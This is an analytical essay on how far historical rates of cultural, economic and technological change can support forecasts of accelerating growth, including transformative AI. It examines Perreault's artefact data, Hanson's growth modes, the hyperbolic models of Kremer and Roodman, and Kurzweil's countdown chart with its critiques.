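To allow for differences in generation length, he repeated the analysis using change per generation, leaving out the fossils and assuming a human generation of 20 years. His coefficients imply that artefacts changed roughly 35 to 40 times as much per generation as animals did, over intervals of one to 1,000 years. Culture thus lets a slow-breeding species change its equipment faster than its genes could change. This supports one premise of the argument that machines evolve, that they change faster than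 living things, though the difference is much smaller than Butler's professor supposed.

Perreault's lines give an estimate of how much of the professor's contrast comes from the intervals he chose. Technologies measured over a thousand years change at about 349 darwins. Animals measured over twenty million years change at about 0.02 darwins, so technology appears some 15,000 times faster. When both are measured over a thousand years, technology appears less than six times faster.

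### Two hundred years against ten thousand

The same correction applies when someone compares recent technology with older technology. On Perreault's cultural line, the rate is proportional to the interval raised to the power −0.599. A period of 10,000 years is 50 times as long as one of 200 years, so the expected ratio of the rates is:

50^0.599 ≈ 10.4

A rate measured over 200 years therefore looks about ten times as fast as one measured over 10,000 years, even when the process is the same. The line gives about 914 darwins for the shorter period and 88 for the longer one. We should expect this comparison to show an apparent tenfold acceleration between the age of early farming and the age of industry even if technology had never accelerated.

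Projecting the short record forwards makes the size of the error clearer. At 914 darwins, a stone point 5 cm long would grow to about 6 cm in 200 years. At the same rate, it would be more than 450 metres long after 10,000 years. The fitted line instead implies a change by a factor of about 2.4 over 10,000 years, which would make the point 12 cm long. This assumes that the line holds at 10,000 years and that the change is an increase, since the formula ignores direction.

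In Perreault's data, an artefact series ten times as old as another had a typical rate of change about 44% lower. He suggests that this is partly because decay and loss leave longer gaps between older recovered samples. None of the models he reports includes both age and interval, so we can't tell from them how much acceleration would remain after correcting for interval length. Part of the apparent speeding up of material culture comes from shorter intervals, and some of it may be real.

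Other features of the record can also make change seem to accelerate. *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution* points out that people know more about recent inventions than about ancient ones, and that a larger population contains more potential inventors. *Cultural Evolution as a Non-Stationary Stochastic Process* (2016) uses Perreault's result to question whether culture accelerates at all, and suggests a unit of time that adjusts for population. World population has grown tenfold since industry began, so the modern pace would be much lower in such a unit. That adjustment is useful for measuring how productive each inventor is, but predicting how different the world will be in 2050 still requires calendar years.

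### What artefact dimensions leave out

Perreault's measurements of artifact dimensions are a poor guide to capability. A thicker window pane isn't necessarily better, and the length of a clay pipe's stem is unrelated to intelligence. Dimensions also don't capture the replacement of one kind of tool by another. If hunters exchange their bows for rifles, the series of arrowhead measurements ends, even though the hunters' equipment has changed more than it did in the previous thousand years.

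Most of the artefacts are also pre-industrial or from small workshops. A few, such as nineteenth-century window glass, date from the industrial period, but the collection contains no steam engines or computers. Perreault questions how far the findings extend to institutions, languages or information technology.

Perreault's method may also underestimate the fastest cultural change. To be reasonably sure that one group of artefacts descended from another, he used series from populations that stayed in the same place. When pottery changes abruptly, an archaeologist often can't tell whether the local potters adopted a new style or new people moved in, so Perreault expects his sample to contain too few rapid changes. The difference between technology's faster rate of change and that of animals could therefore be larger than he measured, particularly over short intervals.

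### Songs, cars and finches

In 2020, Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues found instead that modern products changed at rates close to those of animal populations. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they studied 17,094 American hit songs from 1960 to 2010, 2,210 car models from 1950 to 2010, 2,203 novels from 1840 to 1890, and 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal* from 1960 to 2008. They tracked many traits in each group, such as loud guitars in songs, engine power in cars and the share of novels about the English aristocracy.

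| | Perreault | Lambert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural traits | Dimensions of artefacts | Musical features, topics of texts, specifications of cars |
| Period | Mostly pre-industrial | 1840 to 2010 |
| Unit | Darwins | Haldanes |
| Animals | 503 rates from many species, living and fossil | Well-known field studies of short-lived animals |
| Result | Culture faster at intervals of a year or more | Rates broadly similar |

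The units explain some of the difference. Suppose the average length of cars and the average length of finches' beaks each grow by 5% in ten generations. If the generations are equally long, the two rates are the same in darwins. But if individual beaks typically differ by 5% and cars by 25%, the rate is about 0.1 haldanes for the beaks and 0.02 for the cars. Rates in haldanes are low for populations whose members vary widely, and hit songs vary a great deal. Cosmos' *modern culture actually isnt evolving that quickly* reports that Lambert and colleagues chose haldanes because variation within a population is the raw material of evolution. This makes sense for studying selection, but a forecaster usually wants to know how far the average will move.

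The animals differ too. Lambert and colleagues used Darwin's finches, moths and snails that biologists had studied hoping to see evolution happen, and they think these species evolve at close to the fastest rate for animals. Perreault objected in Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) that such animals have generations of about a year. He would compare culture with a species whose generations are as long as ours. Leroi replied that a song's offspring are the later songs it inspires, so songs also have generations of about a year. He agreed that even the slowest-changing cultural products in the study change faster than human biology.

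Both comparisons are reasonable because they answer different questions. Perreault's shows what culture adds to a long-lived species, while Leroi's treats songs themselves as a population. The two results are also closer than they seem. Over an interval of fifty years, Perreault's lines show technology changing only about three times as fast as animals in general, and the difference would be smaller if technology were compared with unusually fast-changing animals.

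Lambert and colleagues attribute the slow long-term change to forces that pull traits back towards an average. Leroi suggests that audiences like moderate novelty. For example, guitar rock sounds fresh after an absence, musicians imitate it until listeners tire of it, and it later returns. Such reversals produce fast change from year to year but little change over fifty years. But the study doesn't cover computers or mobile phones, and Leroi told Inside Science that computers would "almost certainly" be found to be evolving very fast compared with living things. The study's findings on songs and novels are therefore weak evidence about the technologies that matter most for machine intelligence.

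### Growth in a steady direction

The interval effect should disappear when change is steady and in one direction. A quantity that doubles every two years changes at about 347,000 darwins, whether measured over two years or twenty. Perreault's line gives a typical cultural rate of about 3,600 darwins over twenty years, almost a hundred times lower. A forecaster with a reliable twenty-year record of such doubling can't dismiss the fast rate as a product of short intervals.

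Gingerich tested the contrast between directed and undirected change using data from D. S. Falconer's mouse experiment. For 23 generations, Falconer bred six lines of mice for large size and six for small size, and left another six unselected. The slopes were −0.236 in the large lines and −0.145 in the small lines, both close to the 0 expected of steady change. In the unselected lines the slope was −0.837. The large mice gained about 0.11 standard deviations per generation on average, whether Gingerich calculated the rates over one generation or three.

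The average stayed the same because he kept the signs of the individual rates, so accidental decreases offset accidental increases. The log-log plot uses absolute values, which turn every decrease into a positive rate and inflate the results at short intervals. Measurements of progress in machines should therefore count setbacks as negative changes.

Measurement error still makes short records of steady growth imprecise. A quantity that doubles every two years grows about 6% in two months, so if the measured change is off by about 10%, the error is larger than the true growth. Over twenty years the quantity grows about a thousandfold, and the same error hardly matters. The recent records that forecasters use for AI systems cover periods between these two lengths.

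Directed change isn't necessarily steady, either. De Lisle and Svensson simulated three kinds of directed evolution. With constant selection in one direction, the rate was the same at every interval. When the best size jumped to a new value and stayed there, the population changed quickly at first and then slowed as it approached that value. When the best size moved at a constant speed, the population started slowly and accelerated until it matched that speed. In the last two cases, as with the spread of "day-ta", the early pace was a poor guide to the later pace.

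Industrial technology probably combines these patterns. Some qualities of machines have kept improving for generations, while fashions in their size and shape have come and gone. The correction of about ten therefore applies to traits that behave like Perreault's artefacts, and applying it to a steadily improving quantity would underestimate how fast it improves. A forecaster can find out which case applies by checking whether total improvement, on a logarithmic scale, has grown in proportion to elapsed time.

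Historians also chose the boundaries of the industrial period because technology began to change quickly then. O'Meara and Beaulieu describe a similar bias in biology, where researchers study short periods mainly when they expect to detect change. A fairer test would compare the industrial period with other stretches of about 250 years, using the same measure for all of them. Archaeologists can rarely date older tools precisely enough to do this, and the industrial period is only one such stretch.

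## How many observations the industrial period provides

The industrial period has lasted about 250 years and includes fewer than ten doublings of world output and one case of a society industrialising without another to copy. A forecaster could count years, doublings or cases as observations, and the right choice depends on the question. The question of whether the industrial pace will last has the fewest observations.

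### Years, doublings and cases

Annual figures overstate the evidence because each year inherits most of its machines, workers and knowledge from the year before. Statisticians often correct for this with an effective sample size. If neighbouring figures have a correlation of ρ, then *n* of them tell us about as much about the average as this many independent ones:

n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

If the correlation between consecutive years is 0.9, 250 annual figures provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. That information covers only the industrial period, just as reading a thermometer every minute on a July day gives a very precise average for that day but no information about January.

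Counting each country as a separate observation doesn't help much. Belgium, Germany, the United States and Japan all industrialised after Britain, but they bought or copied British machines and hired people who knew how to run them. Their histories show how quickly industry spreads, but not how often it begins.

Farming provides a better sample than the industrial revolution does, because people in the Middle East, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes began to farm without learning from one another. Archaeologists can compare these regions to see what they had in common. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we’re heading for an intelligence explosion*, the historian Ian Morris describes a long shift from tens of thousands of local experiments towards a single global one. As societies connect, they provide fewer independent cases, so there will be no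 second industrial revolution to compare with the first.

### Whether Britain's lead was luck

The economic historian N. F. R. Crafts worked out what a single case implies in an argument he circulated in 1975 and published in 1977. Many of his colleagues had asked why England industrialised before France. In *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, Crafts (1975) narrowed the question to two inventions in cotton spinning, James Hargreaves's spinning jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame, and asked why both were English.

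Crafts pointed out that one observation is not enough to fit an equation in which the date of the inventions depends on several proposed causes, such as wages, farming methods or scientific knowledge, plus an error term for chance. Adding the countries that followed England would not solve this, because there are too few of them, they imitated England, and their supposed causes tend to occur together. Some features of the English economy that historians praise may even have held it back, and we can't tell which ones from the outcome alone.

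He compared England's industrializing before France to a football result. Walsall, a minor club, beat the much stronger Arsenal 2–0 in the FA Cup in the 1932–33 season, but that doesn't show Walsall would have won most of a long series of matches. Similarly, suppose we start with no idea of England's chance of industrializing before France, and treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After seeing England come first once, there is still a 25% probability that France had been more likely to do so.

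Crafts also had evidence that the race was close. In figures he took from the economic historian W. W. Rostow, French industrial output more than quadrupled between 1700 and 1780 while Britain's roughly doubled, and income per head rose by 27% in France and 29% in Britain. French inventors nearly anticipated the jenny at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s. Once England had the machines, each success made the next more likely, so its large lead in 1790 is weak evidence that it had a large advantage in 1740.

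He separated the question of why England was first from that of why industry began in the eighteenth century. The inventions may have been almost certain to appear somewhere in Europe by 1800, even if their location was a matter of luck. He did not claim that the industrial revolution was pure accident, or that France was the country most likely to industrialise first.

Rostow replied in a 1978 comment, "No Random Walk". He had argued in earlier work, which Crafts quotes, that Britain stood out for the scale of its inventive effort and the number of entrepreneurs who put inventions to use. This is a reason to think Britain had the better chance, which is compatible with Crafts's view, but it doesn't show how much better. Crafts answered the same year in *Entrepreneurship and a Probabilistic View of the British Industrial Revolution*. The two men held similar views on timing. Rostow thought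 that without Britain the take-off would have come elsewhere before long, probably also in cotton.

The argument continued in 1995, when the historian David Landes published *Some further thoughts on accident in history* in reply to Crafts. The economic historian Joel Mokyr calls the 1977 article influential and "only partly tongue in cheek". Other scholars have kept looking for causes. History Today's *The Industrial Revolution* reports Robert Allen's argument that high wages and cheap energy and capital made the jenny worth buying in England but not in France, and describes it as compelling but too simple.

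Allen's approach avoids part of Crafts's objection. A historian can compare the cost of a jenny with the wages it saved in each country without needing a second industrial revolution. This comparison can show that English manufacturers had a reason to adopt the machine, but we would need more economies with high wages and cheap coal to learn how often such economies industrialise. Crafts later reviewed explanations of this kind in *Industrialization* (2014).

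### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson tried to learn more from the industrial record by placing it in a longer series. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until December 2000) models the value of everything people had produced since two million BC, using 54 data points. There are no economic statistics for most of that time, so the series relies on population estimates and the assumption that most people lived near subsistence.

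Each of his growth modes starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows faster than the rest until it dominates. In his preferred version, the old part *x* and the new part *y* combine like this:

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When *a* is 1, the two parts add up. A large *a* makes the switch sudden, and an *a* close to zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting *a* was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, two activities that competed for the same land and labour. It was 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, two activities that helped each other.

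| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of world product | Speed relative to previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 | Not applicable |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | More than 9.2 | About 140 times |

Eight doublings multiply a quantity by 256, so each completed mode enlarged the world economy a few hundred times. The date for industry looks odd because the transition was gradual, and industry raised output long before it dominated. The world economy had never doubled in 6.3 years, and Hanson attributed the actual doubling time of about 15 years to the transition being only half complete.

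The model provides the best answer to the complaint that the industrial record is too short. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list post by Hanson (1998), put the age of the current mode at about a century and its doubling time at 15 years. That makes nearly seven doublings, compared with about nine in two million years of hunting. If the length of a record should be measured in doublings, the industrial record is about as long as those of the earlier modes, and anyone who rejects it as too short should also reject the hunting record.

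Hanson suggests that the number of chances to discover a new mode may be proportional to the size of the economy, so a larger economy would run through its chances sooner. That is a reason to measure time in economic doublings. But some causes of change depend on other quantities. Children take about as long to grow up as they did in 1760, and a mine runs out according to the total amount extracted. If coal use doubles every 20 years, people burn slightly more coal in the latest 20 years than in all earlier history combined. Counting doublings corrects for the speed of growth, but it doesn't show that growth will last for a set number of doublings.

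Hanson tested the model by forecasting twentieth-century growth in world product using only data up to 1900. The version that adds four exponential terms predicted 35-fold growth, and his series shows 37-fold growth. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth. The first result is impressive, although Hanson knew how the century had turned out when he chose the form of the model. The test also concerns whether an existing mode of growth persists, whereas his best-known forecast is about the arrival of a new one.

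### What two transitions can predict

To predict the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes had. He divided the industrial doubling time by the earlier speedup factors. His results varied enormously between versions of the model.

| Version | Next doubling time |
|---|---|
| Post of June 1998 | One month to four years |
| May 2000, four exponentials added together | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years |
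| May 2000, preferred version | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
| December 2000, abstract | Days |

The longest of these figures is 160 times the shortest, and both appear in the May 2000 paper, which fits the same data in two ways. When Hanson added exponentials together, he needed an extra mode with a 58-year doubling time between farming and industry. This split the industrial revolution into two accelerations, of about 15 times and 4 times. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by the smaller of these gives four years. His preferred version treats the industrial revolution as a single acceleration of more than a hundred times, which gives about two weeks. The forecast therefore depends on whether the industrial revolution counts as one transition or two.

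Hanson called the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks "remarkably precise". One of its three values comes from a jump between the growth of animal brains and the growth of the early human population. He acknowledged that brain size isn't a measure of world product, and excluding that jump leaves two transitions.

Two similar numbers can look like a pattern by chance. In the preferred version, the speed of growth doubled 7.9 times at the start of farming and 7.2 times at the start of industry. If we treat these as two random draws from a normal distribution, the standard formula for a 95% prediction interval puts the next value between about −0.2 and 15.3. The next doubling time could then be anything from seven years, slightly longer than in the industrial mode, to an hour and a half. The range is wide because two observations give very little information about how much such numbers vary.

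The predicted dates are no firmer. The preferred version put the next mode in 1976 or 1996 if industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming had, and both years had passed when Hanson wrote. He got 2067 and 2075 by counting doublings only after a mode becomes dominant. *A note on historical economic growth* calls his forecast a reasonable best guess but says there is no strong reason for the modes to follow a pattern. The abstract of the final version of Hanson's paper says only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

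His model also implies that a jump would come with little warning. In one illustration, a new mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it makes growth about 6% faster (a rate of 5% would become 5.3%). By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. On this view, decades of steady growth are not evidence against a coming jump, so the model is hard to test before the jump either happens or fails to happen.

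### More people, more ideas

The main alternative to growth modes is continuous acceleration. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a model in which a larger population produces more inventions, because each person has some chance of a useful idea and everyone can use the same idea at once. Better techniques yield more food, and when most people live near subsistence, more food supports more people, who have more ideas. Growth therefore speeds up without any change in individual ability.

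Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the pattern in its simplest form as:

growth rate = s × yᴮ

Here *y* is the size of the population or economy, and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. If *B* is 1, an economy twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate. With any positive *B*, growth is hyperbolic, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. At Roodman's estimate of 0.55, a doubling that takes 100 years is followed by one of 68 years, then 47, then 32. Infinitely many doublings fit into about 315 years, so the curve goes to infinity within that time.

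Nobody expects output to become infinite, as the equation predicts, because the equation leaves out limits on energy and materials. Its users disagree about how much of the rest of its forecast to accept. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to 2,000 years of population estimates and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. World population is now growing by less than 1% a year, so their forecast has failed.

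Kremer estimated *B* at 1.22, using world population up to 1960. He also tested the mechanism on the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, which rising seas cut off from one another about ten thousand years ago. When Europeans arrived, these places ranked in the same order by technology as by size, with the Old World first and Flinders Island, whose people had died out, last. Five places would match this way by chance once in 120 times. But the Old World also had more plants and animals suited to farming, so its size may not explain its lead. The comparison is still better evidence for the mechanism than a curve through world totals, because the places were independent.

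Roodman, an economist then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, added chance to the model. In his version, random shocks occur continually and each one affects later growth, so a plague or a bad century can delay everything that follows. Fitted to world product since 10,000 BC, the model gives 2047 as the median date of the explosion and a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that none ever comes. No historical evidence could justify that much certainty. The calculation assumes that the equation holds forever and does not include the chance that it is the wrong equation.

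The fit also looks better than it should. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, but only about a fifth would if the model had the right amount of randomness. This is probably because the ancient figures are too smooth. Scholars estimated many of them by drawing plausible curves between a few better-known dates.

Roodman's theoretical argument deserves more weight than his date. In standard growth models, economists usually assume that some input, such as technology or population, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman shows that if every input depends on output, steady growth almost never occurs, and the economy tends either to accelerate or to decline. In one pair of simulations, inputs that start at 0.03117 lead to an explosion around 1800, while inputs that start at 0.03107 lead to permanent poverty. On this account,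 we should expect long-run acceleration, and the puzzle is why rich countries have grown steadily for two centuries. Roodman also criticizes Hanson's model for implying that the growth processes behind farming and industry were already at work among our ape-like ancestors.

### What the ancient figures can decide

In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the data are too poor to tell continuous acceleration from a few separate jumps. Estimates of world population before 1500 are largely guesses, and even in the 1970s, counts of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. When he fitted the equation to population figures up to 1700, he got a *B* between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so those figures don't rule out steady exponential growth over the whole farming era.

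We can illustrate the problem by calculating the growth rate of world population between the years 1 and 1700 and extending it back another ten thousand years. The figure for 1700 is about 600 million, but estimates for the year 1 range from about 170 million to 300 million.

| Population in the year 1 | Growth to 1700 | Implied population in 10,000 BC |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 3.5 times | 100,000 |
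| 300 million | 2 times | 5 million |

The usual estimate of world population in 10,000 BC is about 4 million. The lower and higher estimates for the year 1 are both credible, but they support different models. If the lower one is right, growth was much slower before that date than after it, so it accelerated, whereas if the higher one is right, a constant rate fits the whole period fairly well.

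Garfinkel also thought the economies of foragers, farmers and factories were so different that it would be surprising if one equation described them all. Farmers could accumulate animals and cleared land, which wandering groups could not, and industrial economies added fossil fuels, mass schooling and organised research. Evidence from ancient campsites suggests that separate surges occurred in different regions after intensive farming began there. Critics replied that archaeologists may date "intensive" farming by the surge itself, and that a long list of differences between farming and industry would more naturally produce gradual change, unless something made them all arrive together.

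Roodman accepted part of the criticism. He said that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and that the economy in 1820 was surprisingly large compared with what his own model predicted from data only up to 1700. But he objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* equals 1, when any value above zero produces an explosion. He also wanted critics to specify how much random error they expected, because otherwise nobody can say which model fits better. He added that growth in episodes is not reassuring, because Hanson's ever-faster modes also lead to explosive growth.

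Garfinkel is right about the data, and Roodman is right that the choice of model doesn't settle whether growth can speed up again. The choice matters more for what a forecaster should watch. If acceleration is continuous, growth should already be rising, and a forecaster can check that against recent decades.

### Slower growth since about 1970

World output grew by about 5% a year between 1950 and the early 1970s and has since averaged a little over 3%. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the late 1960s, and the rate has since more than halved. Under the hyperbolic model, a world economy several times larger than that of 1970 should be growing considerably faster, not more slowly.

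Without random shocks, the equation implies that world product becomes infinite in 1 / (B × growth rate) years. For that to happen 28 years after 2019, with *B* at 0.55, growth in 2019 would have to be about 6.5% a year. Roodman reports that world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of about 3.7% a year. At that rate the date moves to about 2069, and it keeps moving later for as long as growth fails to rise.

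The most likely reason is that richer people now have fewer children, so more output no longer produces more people, which breaks a link in Kremer's loop. Kremer's estimate stops in 1960, just before world birth rates fell. Ideas may also be getting harder to find. In the United States, research spending has risen much faster than productivity. Roodman shows that this alone needn't stop acceleration as long as output feeds back into every input, but it no longer feeds back into population, which is one of those inputs. The hyperbolic forecast therefore requires a substitute for extra people. Roodman thinks artificial intelligence is the most plausible candidate, but population data can't show whether machines will be able to fill that role.

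Hanson's model fits better, because he expects steady growth within a mode, but growth since 2000 has been slower than he predicted. His preferred version implies that world product should have multiplied by about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019, as industry approached its full growth rate, while the version with a 15-year doubling time implies about 2.4. The standard figure is 2. His historical series gives more weight to new products than most do, so part of the gap may come from measurement. The shortfall is evidence against his 6.3-year doubling time but has little bearing on whether a faster mode will follow.

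A third reading needs neither model. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) finds that productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by roughly the same amount each year, rather than by the same percentage. An economy that starts at 100 and adds 2 a year grows by 2% at first and by 1% fifty years later, even though the yearly gain hasn't changed. For the distant past he finds straight stretches with different slopes, so this account also has jumps. Its implications for the future are very different, because each doubling on a straight line takes twice as long as the last.

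The date of infinity depends heavily on which years a forecaster includes. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that data from about AD 0 to 500 put the date between 1700 and 2000, while data from 500 to 1000 put it around 2100. Hanson's hyperbolic fit gave 2004, with an average error of 10%, compared with less than 2% for his growth modes. Johansen and Sornette (2000) estimated 2052, plus or minus ten years, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. Roodman's date falls within that range, but the two estimates use much of the same history, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

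### What one case can establish

One case is enough to show that something is possible. Before 1800, nobody had seen the world economy double within a human lifetime, and a careful forecaster with five thousand years of farming records might have ruled it out. It has since doubled repeatedly, sometimes in 15 years. Open Philanthropy uses this history to argue that 120 years of roughly steady growth are too few to rule out another acceleration. The argument is sound, and it counts equally against certainty that growth will speed up.

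How often such accelerations happen is much harder to estimate. A review in The New York Review of Books describes the simplest chance explanation, which supposes that ten places each had the same small probability of industrialising in every century since the year 1. After 180 failures (ten places over 18 centuries), England industrialised around 1800. At the usual 95% level, that record is consistent with any probability from about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 50 for each place and century. With ten places, the average wait for an industrial revolution could therefore be anywhere from 500 to 70,000 years.

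Duration is also uncertain because the industrial mode hasn't ended, so its length so far is only a minimum. In Hanson's model, hunting and farming each lasted for eight or nine doublings, but both ended when a faster mode overtook them, so neither is an example of a mode that ran out of fuel, people or ideas. There are no observations of what follows an industrial economy.

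## Whether one law of acceleration covers life and technology

Industry has existed for about 250 years and life for almost four billion. If one process drives both, forecasters can treat the industrial period as the latest part of a long record. Ray Kurzweil argued for such a process in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expects a "Singularity" around 2045, when technology will change so quickly that it transforms human life irreversibly. The AI researcher François Chollet, by contrast, thinks civilisation has been improving its own problem-solving for thousands of years and has made only steady progress.

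### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls his theory the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, an anniversary selection of his essays, sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. Each stage of evolution provides tools that speed up the next. DNA kept a record of successful designs, for example, and computers now help engineers to design better computers.
2. Technology continues biological evolution, so it accelerates for the same reason.
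3. As a technology becomes more useful, people invest more in it, so its growth rate rises too. The computing power a dollar buys took three years to double in the early twentieth century, two years around 1950, and later about one.
4. Every method reaches a limit, but another replaces it. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer keep a vacuum inside them, and by then transistors were already selling in portable radios.
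5. The resources behind this growth are "relatively unbounded", so it can continue.

He concludes that the rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years. Ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024, so he expects about a thousand times as much change in the twenty-first century as in the twentieth. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, he treats this trend as proof that the Singularity is inevitable.

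The feedback in the first step is real, but it doesn't guarantee acceleration. If each generation of computers makes designers twice as efficient, but the next design takes twice as much work, progress stays at the same speed. Bacteria have had DNA for billions of years without developing technology, so the tools of one stage don't always lead to the next. The second step has the same weakness as Butler's argument, because evolution has no standard speed.

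### The countdown chart

Kurzweil's main evidence for a single process is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". Each point is an event, such as the origin of life or the first mammals. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next listed event, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, and the gaps between events shrink towards the present. The chart's source notes, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, cite scientific papers for the early dates, including work on traces of life in Greenland rocks more than 3.7 billion years old. Critics mostly dispute the choice of events rather than the dates.

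The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil's chart counts mammals, primates and humans as successive innovations. Someone could make a similar list for cows, from the first mammals some 200 million years ago to hoofed mammals (55 million), the cattle family (20 million) and wild cattle (2 million). That list would accelerate about as fast as the human one for nearly all of the chart, but nobody expects cows to reach a Singularity. Kurzweil chose to follow the one branch of the tree of life that he already knew led to humans.

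The recent events are also a matter of choice. World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil's exponential mythology* (2009) points out that the chart includes the personal computer but not the Moon landing. A critique on the blogging site Science 2.0 argues that events on a list running from galaxies through animals to gadgets are bound to get closer together, because new gadgets appear more often than new kinds of animal.

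We can show how little the events matter by choosing the dates first.

| Years ago | Years to the next date | Gap as a share of the earlier date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 900 million | 90% |
| 100 million | 90 million | 90% |
| 10 million | 9 million | 90% |
| 1 million | 900,000 | 90% |

The last row assumes that the next event was 100,000 years ago. Each gap is 0.9 times the age of the event, so log(gap) = log(age) + log(0.9), which is a straight line on the chart. Storms spaced the same way would give the same line as the first mammals and the first humans.

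The straight line in the table can also appear when nothing has accelerated. If exactly one notable event happened every year for a billion years, a complete chart would be flat, since every gap would be one year. But someone who could name only one event from each tenfold span of time would draw the straight line. Most people remember recent events in finer detail, and historians have more records of them.

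### Fifteen lists with the same pattern

Kurzweil replied that the line doesn't depend on his choice of events. He combined fifteen lists of key events, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and still found the acceleration.

The physicist Theodore Modis had collected those lists for his own research, but in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) he counts only twelve of the fifteen as independent. He reports that he supplied the dates for one list, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that a third came from a biology professor's online class assignment. Only Sagan's list gave dates across the whole period. Modis grouped the 302 events into clusters, using time intervals that were wider for older events, and got 28 milestones from the big bang to the internet. Such intervals favour milestones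 whose ages differ by a constant factor.

His milestones do have that spacing, with each about 2.2 times as old as the next on average. The gap after a milestone is between 35% and 75% of its age in every case but the last, where it is 90%. Either one law sets the timing of galaxies, flowering plants and the printing press, or the people who made the lists included steadily fewer events the further back they went. The second explanation is more plausible, because no known cause connects those events.

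Comparing independent lists can correct their individual mistakes but not a bias they all share. Modis's sources were all written at about the same date, so recent events would tend to seem more important than distant ones in all of them. His list has no milestone between about AD 560 and 1461. A European writing in 1500 would probably have filled that gap with the first universities, the Black Death and the fall of Constantinople in 1453, and the resulting chart would have shown milestones crowding toward 1500. In an afterthought, Modis wonders whether the crowding of recent milestones is only a matter of perception, as someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet.

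The same doubt applies to *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, which fits a hyperbola to these milestones and finds that the curve reaches infinity around 2029. A separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov gives a similar curve. But a list that includes fewer events from the more distant past also produces a hyperbola, which reaches infinity close to the date the list was compiled.

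Better evidence of acceleration comes from measuring the same thing at different times, which a list of milestones doesn't do. Stone tools changed little for hundreds of thousands of years, and world output has grown far faster since 1800 than before. But the acceleration may have a cause that is now weakening. In the critique on Science 2.0, a plot of Kurzweil's events for the last 10,000 years against world population shows the two rising roughly together. If population drove the acceleration, it should fade as population levels off.

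### Why the line can't be extended

The blogger Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line and asked why the Singularity wasn't due already. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a log-log plot (Washington Monthly, *the singularity*, 2005). The writer Kevin Kelly made a related objection in *The Technium*, his online book in progress, arguing that any such graph puts the singularity at "now".

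The dates in the table show why. If their pattern continues, there are events one year ago, a tenth of a year ago, a hundredth of a year ago, and so on, so infinitely many events fall within the past year, whatever today's date is.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, repeated that extending the line is invalid and said that the charts show only that acceleration has occurred. He would extend a trend only when the time axis is linear, as in his graphs of computing performance, and only if new methods are available to sustain it. This rule is reasonable, but it removes the advantage of joining industry and biology in one trend, because his forecast then depends on about a century of computing, which is shorter than the industrial record.

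### S-curves and hidden ceilings

Modis also objects that exponential growth always ends. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly while there is plenty of grass and more slowly as it runs short. The simplest equation for this kind of growth is the logistic, which produces an S-shaped curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time when growth is halfway there, and α sets how steep the curve is. The growth rate is proportional both to the growth so far and to the growth that remains. Early on, nearly all the growth remains, so the curve is almost exponential. When the curve has reached a share *p* of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction *p*/(1 − *p*). The difference is 1% at 1% of the ceiling, 15% at 13%, and 100% at 50%.

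Early data therefore contain very little information about the ceiling. In this example, three quantities start at 1 and at first double every year.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 113 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |

One ceiling is a thousand times higher than the other, but after five years the quantities differ by about 3%, which ordinary measurement error could hide.

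Modis's own estimates have this problem. He fitted an S-curve to world population since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, about 200 times today's population. When he used only the years from 1900 to 2009, the curve was already flattening. He puts the uncertainty of the 1.75 trillion ceiling at up to 75% either way, but that range assumes population follows a single S-curve.

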